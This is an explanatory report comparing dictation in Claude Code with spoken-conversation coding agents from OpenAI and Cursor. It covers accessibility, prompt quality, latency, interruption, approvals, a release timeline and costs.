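*Claude Voice*, by a programmer named Jorge, reports the opposite effect on length, with spoken prompts shorter than typed ones. Jorge began speaking to Claude Code after a fall in a trail race made typing difficult. In the first days, sentences broke off and ideas came out in the wrong order. Pausing to plan each prompt helped, but the spoken prompts were still shorter because holding a long sentence in mind was tiring. Claude responded just as well to the short prompts if the context was clear. Jorge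 now speaks to think through a design or describe how something should behave, and types for most other work.

A simulation gives some reason to plan before speaking. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, had a language model reword written questions as a person might say them, then gave both versions to five models, including the one that did the rewording. They also tested typing errors. On HumanEval, one of their tests, the models solved about 70% of 164 small Python tasks with the original wording. The table shows how much that score fell.

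| Change to the wording | Fall in score, percentage points |
| :--- | :--- |
| Casual speech | 6.2 |
| Casual speech with "um" and similar words removed | 6.7 |
| Speech in the style of a prepared talk | 1.5 |
| Speech compressed into a short written request | 14.4 |
| Typing errors from hitting a neighbouring key | 1.5 |

Removing the hesitations didn't help, so the loss seems to come from how people arrange spoken sentences. The compressed version did worst, probably because the rewriting removed details. Dictation programs that tidy up speech with AI before passing it on may cause the same problem.

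The models in this experiment were small and much weaker than the ones in Claude Code, and they couldn't search a project or ask a question. The size of the loss also varied widely. Hu and colleagues started from complete written questions, so their speakers had no chance to add anything useful. Their results suggest that spoken wording makes models perform worse, but they can't show whether fuller content would make up for the loss.

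### Half an hour of speech and half an hour of typing

In *A new feature for my blog, built using my voice*, Willison (2026) describes adding a newsletter archive to his website while cooking dinner. He used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the ChatGPT desktop app. This was a spoken conversation, so his experience applies only partly to dictation in Claude Code.

Willison typed one instruction to open a preview of the site, then put his laptop in the kitchen and talked. The feature was simple and he already knew roughly what he wanted, but his instructions were still untidy. He asked for the newsletters to stay off the pages that list posts by date, then changed his mind. The model, GPT-6 Astra, understood him and occasionally asked a question.

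After about half an hour, dinner was ready and so was most of the feature. Codex had written:

- the database structure for the newsletters
- four working imports, which collected old and new issues from different places
- public archive pages, whose design he had adjusted by glancing at the preview across the kitchen
- a connection to the site's search engine

He then sat down to review the code. One import fetched newsletters by running Git, but some were in a private repository (a store of code and files), and he wanted to use GitHub's programming interface for those. He had also put off creating a new API key until he was at the keyboard. He spent another half hour typing prompts, fixing the import and adjusting the pages before publishing the feature.

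Willison concludes that spoken conversation is better for doing two things at once than for everyday programming. For detailed work, he finds it quicker to paste in an example or an error message, or to highlight the code that needs changing, than to describe it aloud. His account doesn't show that speaking was faster, since he might have finished sooner by typing from the start. But he gave up little by talking for half an hour while he cooked, because he would otherwise have had a podcast or TikTok on.

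Dictation in Claude Code would be less useful in the kitchen, because the cook would have to press a key for every prompt and read every answer. But it suits his other way of working quite well, because in hold mode a programmer can paste an error message into the prompt box and then explain aloud what to do about it.

### Speaking in a shared office

Willison mostly works from home and says he would never talk to his computer like this in a shared workspace. Clement Levallois, who runs the site nocodefunctions, spent an hour in spoken conversation with Codex. He enjoyed it and felt as if he were working with a colleague, but thought it needed a quiet room.

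In the Auckland study, all 20 of the students' coded remarks about speech and the speaker's surroundings were negative, and another 18 remarks complained about equipment, such as a laptop without a microphone. Dictation is less intrusive than spoken conversation because the computer stays silent, but colleagues still hear the prompts, and a 120-word explanation takes 48 seconds to say.

### Programmers with hand injuries

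For people who find typing painful, the number of key presses matters more than speed. A 120-word prompt has 600 characters, by the usual convention of five characters a word. Dhakal's volunteers pressed 1.17 keys per character, including corrections. At that rate, typing the prompt takes about 700 key presses, while dictating and sending it in tap mode can take two.

Programmers with repetitive strain injury were using speech long before coding agents existed, but the tools were hard to learn. Jon Udell, who describes decades of the injury in *Talking to Claude Code and Codex* (2026), periodically tried the dictation program Dragon and found it "hopeless for code". He also recalls a 2013 demonstration by Tavis Rudd, who had built a large special vocabulary for commands, punctuation and moving the cursor. Udell admired the system but knew he wouldn't learn the vocabulary.

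Talon, a later program, also relies on commands. It responds to short phrases that trigger actions, while Dragon and Whisper mostly transcribe longer passages (Fileside, 2025). According to *Speaking in code*, Talon transcribes nothing by default, and the user has to install scripts that define what it should listen for. *Voice Coding with Talon* gives two examples from a year of daily use: "slap" presses Enter, and "go line 42" moves to that line. Fileside warns that setting up Talon requires some skill with Git and Python.

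Learning to program by voice can be worth the effort. *Talon* is by a programmer whose hand pain became severe in November 2019 and who could type for no more than half an hour a day for six months. Learning Talon let the programmer return to work by late 2020. The programmer also mentions the risk of straining the voice, which applies to any heavy use of speech.

A coding agent removes the need to speak in code. Suppose a programmer wants the login page to refuse an empty password, which might begin with this line of Python:

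```
if password == "":
```

A programmer dictating code word for word has to say something like "if password equal equal quote quote colon", then dictate the lines that follow. With Claude Code, "make the login page refuse an empty password" is enough. In *I Ditched My Keyboard for Voice Coding*, Zakharov calls dictating brackets and quotes "a nightmare" and says speech became practical for him once he could tell Claude what code to write.

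Udell now directs Claude Code and Codex by speech, using his own Whisper set-up. He lists 18 changes, made with almost no typing, from a single evening's release of his program. The list shows that someone with injured hands can get a lot of ordinary work done this way, but it isn't a measure of productivity, since one of the 18 changes cancels another.

OpenAI's *How Codex voice mode helps Jeremy Rose keep coding with less pain* (2026) describes an engineer who has had a strain injury for more than 20 years. Rose asks Codex to show him a function, reads it on the screen, and says what to change. He still uses a mouse and keyboard, but far less. Rose works on Codex and OpenAI published the story, so it is hardly independent evidence. But his preference for reading code over hearing it supports Claude Code's approach of taking spoken input and replying in text.

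### When the key itself is the problem

Claude Code's default recording mode, hold mode, is awkward for some of the people who would benefit most from speaking. Dictating a 120-word prompt means holding the space bar for 48 seconds, which could be painful for someone with an injured hand or difficult for someone with a tremor. With meta+k, the programmer would have to hold two keys.

Tap mode avoids the long press, but the second tap normally sends the prompt too, so a user who wants to check the text first has to hold a key instead. Anthropic documents no setting for tapping to start and stop, then reading the transcript before sending it. Such a setting would be useful because people with injured hands could then catch misheard words before sending, as everyone else can by default.

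Talon is still the better tool for someone who can't press keys at all, because it can control the whole computer. With a script that handles ordinary sentences, the user could dictate a prompt for Claude and say "slap" to send it.

Blind programmers, many of whom type well, instead have trouble following what Claude Code displays. Three weeks after the voice announcement, Hinderer (2026) complained in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue* that Claude Code drew its own cursor, which screen readers (programs that read the screen aloud) could not easily track. Users editing a prompt couldn't tell where they were in the text. Dictation makes this worse if the user then has to find a misheard word in the middle of a sentence.

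Claude Code now has an optional screen reader mode, which replaces boxes and animations with labelled lines of plain text that a screen reader can read in order. *LipCoder* (2026) presents a VS Code extension that combines spoken input with sound output made for programming, and reports an exploratory evaluation with blind and low-vision programmers.

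## How dictation differs from spoken conversation with a coding agent

Dictation lets the user speak to Claude Code, but Claude Code doesn't answer aloud. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, released tools that do. With these tools, a programmer can ask for a change, hear a reply and keep talking while the agent works. Anthropic offers spoken conversation in its Claude apps, but apparently still not in Claude Code.

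### The steps in each design

A programmer who dictates gives instructions directly to the coding agent. In the spoken conversations that OpenAI and Cursor offer, a separate AI voice model talks with the user and passes tasks to the coding agent. The table's example is a request to make the login page refuse an empty password.

| Step | Dictation in Claude Code | Spoken conversation |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
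| Starting | The user holds or taps a key | The user opens a call, and the microphone stays on |
| Asking | A recogniser turns the speech into text | The voice model answers, asks a question or passes on a task |
| Checking | In the default setting, the user can correct the text before sending it | The user hears a reply, perhaps after the work has begun |
| Working | Claude edits and tests the code | The coding agent edits and tests the code while the conversation continues |
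| Reporting | Claude replies in writing | The user hears a short update and can read the details on the screen |

### Why talking and coding need separate models

People expect a quick answer when they talk, but a coding agent may need many minutes to finish a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this over three generations of ChatGPT's voice feature.

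OpenAI's original voice mode used one model to transcribe speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. Responses were slow, and information could get lost between the models. OpenAI then built Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model took in and produced sound. It was faster, but it relied on silence to decide when the user had finished, so it could interrupt someone who had only paused to think. This would be a nuisance for programmers, who may well pause while explaining a problem.

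GPT-Live, released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. For harder questions it uses a stronger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and it can keep talking while that model runs.

Justin Uberti, OpenAI's head of realtime AI, explained in InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026) how OpenAI keeps the stronger model from holding up the conversation. Only audio processing and the voice model run on the fast path. Tools, saved data and requests to other models run separately, so the voice model doesn't have to wait for them. OpenAI also sends the audio over WebRTC, a system for live audio and video with built-in error recovery. Claude Code's simpler WebSocket connection is enough for dictation, where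 a short delay only makes the text appear later.

Before launch, OpenAI fed real voice traffic to GPT-Live and discarded its answers. The system slowed down under load in ways that tests with artificial speech had not shown. In some regions, for example, the processors running the model were in a different place from those supplying them with data.

### How tasks and results pass between the models

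OpenAI calls the handover "delegation". Its guides describe how other companies can build voice agents with GPT-Live, so OpenAI's own apps may differ in some details.

The developer gives GPT-Live a list of what the working model, or backend, can do. For a coding agent, the list might include searching the project and running tests. GPT-Live starts a task by putting a special marker in its output. According to OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that work has started. Someone listening from across the room could therefore wait for a task that never began.

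The backend also needs the conversation to determine what the user wants. OpenAI can supply it automatically, or the developer can assemble it from transcripts. OpenAI warns that transcripts may contain mistakes, and its sample instructions tell the backend to ask about an unclear detail instead of guessing. By contrast, auto mode in Claude Code encourages Claude to continue without asking.

When the developer's own program runs the backend, it returns results to GPT-Live as texts of up to 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. The program labels each text as something to say aloud or as background. While the agent is still running the login tests, the program can send that status as background, and GPT-Live can mention it if the user asks. When the agent has finished, the program can send a result for GPT-Live to announce.

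GPT-Live paraphrases the text it speaks. This is fine for "your appointment is at two", but riskier for a report on code. If the agent reports that 14 tests passed and that it skipped one, GPT-Live might shorten this to "the tests pass", even though the skipped test could be the one for empty passwords.

### Cursor's voice chat

Cursor introduced spoken conversation on 6 November 2026. According to Cursor's *Voice Chat with Agents* (2026), users start a call with a waveform button, which appears when the agent is idle and the prompt box is empty. On an iPhone, they can also call a new agent by saying "Hey Siri, call Cursor", and can mute or end the call from the lock screen.

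Grok Voice, from the AI company xAI, talks with the user, and the agent in their chat does the coding. While the agent works, the user can ask what it has changed, check on a run or search earlier messages and calls. In a project with several agents, the user can also switch between them.

The coding agent gives short progress notes and a brief answer at the end, so the user usually hears a summary instead of the full written reply. For the login repair, the summary might be "The login page now rejects empty passwords, and the tests pass." The user still has to check the changed lines on the screen.

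Cursor has kept dictation on a separate microphone button next to the call button. Earlier Cursor releases called dictation "Voice Mode", as Anthropic did in Claude Code. Replit, another coding service, also uses the name for dictation in its documentation, *Voice Mode*. Since products with dictation alone can have this name, anyone comparing them should check whether the software answers aloud.

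### Delay and interruption

LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* gives a response time of less than 700 milliseconds for Grok's voice model. The figure comes from LiveKit, which was helping to launch the service, not from Cursor. The aim is to reply quickly, since even a two-second silence can feel awkward in a conversation.

A quick spoken reply doesn't speed up the coding. If the login repair takes three minutes, the programmer waits three minutes with either design. During that time, a programmer in a spoken conversation can ask questions or start another task, while one who dictates can watch Claude's steps on the screen.

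Hearing the result can take longer than reading it. A 375-word update takes two and a half minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, but just over a minute and a half to read at 240, and a reader can skip to the important line. This is a good reason for Cursor to keep its spoken updates short.

Users can easily interrupt the voice in a full-duplex conversation, but interrupting the work may be harder. In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts Claude's work. OpenAI says that interrupting GPT-Live's speech leaves the backend running, and the developer's program must determine whether to cancel the task. GPT-Live may also keep speaking briefly after the user interrupts.

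This could matter if the voice model mistakes "do not delete the old migration" for a request to delete it. The programmer might hear "I'm removing the old migration" and say "stop", but this might only silence the voice while the agent deletes the file. A well-designed coding tool would treat "stop" as a command to cancel the work. Cursor's announcement doesn't explain how its tool handles this.

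Changes of mind are also harder to handle when an agent is editing code. In OpenAI's example, a user changes a booking from Friday to Thursday, and the program should then use Thursday and ignore any results from the Friday request. A coding agent may already have edited several files for the old request, so it would have to undo those edits as well as ignore the old results.

### Checking a request before the agent acts

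OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* recommends dictation for people who want to review and edit their words before sending them. In a spoken conversation, the user has no finished prompt to inspect. The transcript may not match exactly what the user or ChatGPT said, so a programmer who later investigates a deleted file may not find the words that led to the deletion. After dictation, the history contains the text Claude received, even if the recogniser got a word wrong.

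Spoken conversation offers another kind of check, because the voice model can ask a question before it passes on the task. If a programmer asks for a change to "the login file" and the project has two, a question could prevent the wrong edit. A question is less likely to help with a missing "not", because the voice model would have to repeat the instruction and the programmer would have to notice the error by ear.

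Approvals also interrupt hands-free work. When an action needs approval, ChatGPT on the web and on phones shows it on the screen, and the user has to approve it there because those versions don't support spoken approval. This is inconvenient for someone who is cooking or has injured hands, but it is a sensible precaution. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may respond when people nearby are talking to one another, so if spoken approval were allowed, a colleague's "yes" could authorise a command.

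### Code, error messages and file names

Speech is a poor way to convey exact text. An error message can run to forty lines of file names and numbers, which are tedious to read aloud or listen to. With dictation, the programmer can paste the message instead, and can copy code and file names from Claude's written reply.

OpenAI advises developers to give GPT-Live only the relevant facts for the spoken side of a conversation and to leave long tool output and formatted text with the backend. The programmer therefore still needs a screen to read the details.

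ChatGPT Voice users can get around the problem by typing a message or attaching an image during a conversation. On a Mac, they can also turn on a setting called Screen context and say "Take a look at this" to share the window in front of them, according to OpenAI's *Using voice*. Vaughan (2026), in *ChatGPT Voice Meets Codex*, suggests using Screen context for failing tests and error messages, and notes that Windows users didn't have it in July. Sharing a window is quicker than describing an error, but the programmer should first check that it doesn't show a password or customer data.

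### Claude Code was not first

Any report that presented Claude Code's voice feature in March 2026 as something rivals lacked was wrong. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex already had dictation.

| Date | Product | What it added |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 29 October 2025 | Cursor 2.0 | Dictation, called "Voice Mode" |
| Late February 2026 | Codex in the terminal | Dictation, off by default |
| 3 March 2026 | Claude Code | Dictation, called "voice mode", for about 5% of users |
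| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT desktop app | Spoken conversation that can direct Codex |
| 18 September 2026 | Codex in the terminal | Experimental spoken conversation through `/voice` |
| 6 November 2026 | Cursor | Spoken conversation, called "voice chat" |

Willison's *Composer* (2025) covered Cursor 2.0 on the day of its release. Cursor's release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, describe speech-to-text prompts and an option to choose a spoken keyword that started the agent, so users didn't have to press a key to send the prompt. Claude Code doesn't document a keyword option.

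Codex was even closer to what Anthropic announced, since its users also held the space bar to dictate. changelogs-info's *Codex CLI* (2026) dates the version with dictation to 25 February, six days before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI still described the feature as under development, and users had to turn it on in a configuration file, so many people may not have known about it.

### OpenAI's move to spoken conversation

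On 23 July, OpenAI brought GPT-Live to the ChatGPT desktop app, where it could direct Codex. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, reported that users could set a hotkey to start talking while they worked in other apps. Users can start several tasks in one conversation and keep talking while agents complete them in the background.

Vaughan illustrates this with an invented exchange. A developer asks for a Codex task to repair an unreliable test system, then asks for a summary of the previous day's code reviews. The voice model reads out the summary while Codex continues the repair. When the developer asks about the repair, the voice model reports that the tests pass and offers to submit the change for review. Each task runs separately, with the same permissions and approval rules as a typed request.

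OpenAI had also been working on spoken conversation in the terminal. *Voice-Driven Development* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a version of Codex released on 21 July let people talk to it while it ran commands. The September release offered `/voice` as an experimental feature that users had to enable. In Claude Code, the same command turns on dictation.

Clement Levallois, who tried the feature for nocodefunctions, used F8 to start and stop the conversation and F9 to mute the microphone. Claude Code had offered dictation in the terminal for six months when he wrote that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google didn't yet offer voice commands there. He was right if he meant spoken conversation.

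Levallois also got around the problem that stops dictation in Claude Code over SSH. He ran Codex on both his laptop and his server, connected by an SSH tunnel. The laptop's copy handled the microphone and speaker, and the server's copy ran commands and changed files. Anthropic could in principle split Claude Code in a similar way.

OpenAI was still changing the terminal feature in November. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a 5 November fix to how the feature saves speech from long conversations to the chat history. On 18 November, OpenAI added support for setting up voice calls over WebRTC.

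### Voice mode in the Claude apps

Anthropic released a major update to voice mode in its Claude apps on the same day OpenAI connected ChatGPT Voice to Codex. People could now talk to Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, two of Anthropic's more capable models, and switch between models during a conversation. Until then, voice mode had used only Claude Haiku, which Anthropic had chosen for speed.

Voice mode can also use connected tools such as Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. A user can ask Claude to move a meeting or summarise the day's email, and Claude asks for permission before using a tool. People on the free plan get Haiku and one connected tool. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful*, asked Claude to check his reminders, and it pointed out one about booking cinema tickets. ChatGPT's voice mode only offered to explain how to check them. This quick trial covered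 only one task, but it shows that Claude could now act on a spoken request.

In the Claude apps, the user and Claude take turns speaking. Claude listens, pauses to think and then responds, though users can interrupt it mid-sentence. Users choose which Claude model answers them, and Anthropic doesn't describe a separate voice model that keeps talking while a stronger one works, so a more capable model may mean a longer wait. Anthropic tries to limit the wait by using the fastest version of the chosen model.

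None of this lets users hold a spoken conversation with Claude Code. Anthropic lists voice mode only for ordinary chat, but lists dictation for chat, Cowork and Claude Code. The only voice item in version 2.1.335, which Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first recorded on 3 December, is a fix for dictation in VS Code, which had been dropping the last words spoken before the user stopped recording or pressed Send.

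A Claude user can combine voice mode and dictation manually. Anthropic suggests talking through an idea in voice mode on a walk, asking Claude to summarize the plan, and dictating the follow-up at a desk. For a coding task, the programmer could copy the summary into Claude Code, but would need to check it against the project because Claude may not have had access to the code during the conversation.

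### Choosing between them

Dictation is the better choice for a programmer who is at a screen and knows what to ask for. It works well for a long request with exact file names. Anthropic recommends dictation for people who want a written response they can copy or edit.

Spoken conversation makes more sense than dictation when the programmer is supervising work or hasn't yet decided what to do. In *Voice-First Agent Supervision*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user wanted to review work and direct several agents while walking or commuting, and wrote that "the goal is not dictation". The user argued that developers spend more time reviewing and directing as agents become more independent. That is plausible, but reviewing code on a walk is difficult if the spoken report leaves out the code.

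Changes to a page's appearance may be the most natural use. *Full Conversational Voice Mode for Cursor Agents*, another forum request, describes a user who asks for more attractive pricing cards, looks at the result in the browser and says that the shadow is too strong, so the agent lightens it. Neither needs to mention a file name or a line of code, and the user can see at once whether the change worked. Willison did something similar when he adjusted his newsletter archive from across the kitchen.

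Vaughan also recommends voice for directing agents and typing for detailed specifications. Dictation lets the programmer mix the two in one prompt.

Spoken conversation costs more to run than dictation. OpenAI's *Cathetan rilis* (2026), the Javanese edition of its release notes, lists a developer price of 5 cents a minute for GPT-Live, with the backend's work charged separately. Half an hour of talk would therefore cost $1.50 before the backend charges for any coding. ChatGPT subscribers have usage allowances instead. Transcription in Claude Code costs nothing extra.

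An open microphone also picks up more nearby speech than a recording that the user starts and stops with a key. ChatGPT keeps audio clips from GPT-Live conversations for 30 days. Cursor promises not to retain voice chat data when Privacy Mode is on, so its users may want to check that setting before they start a call.
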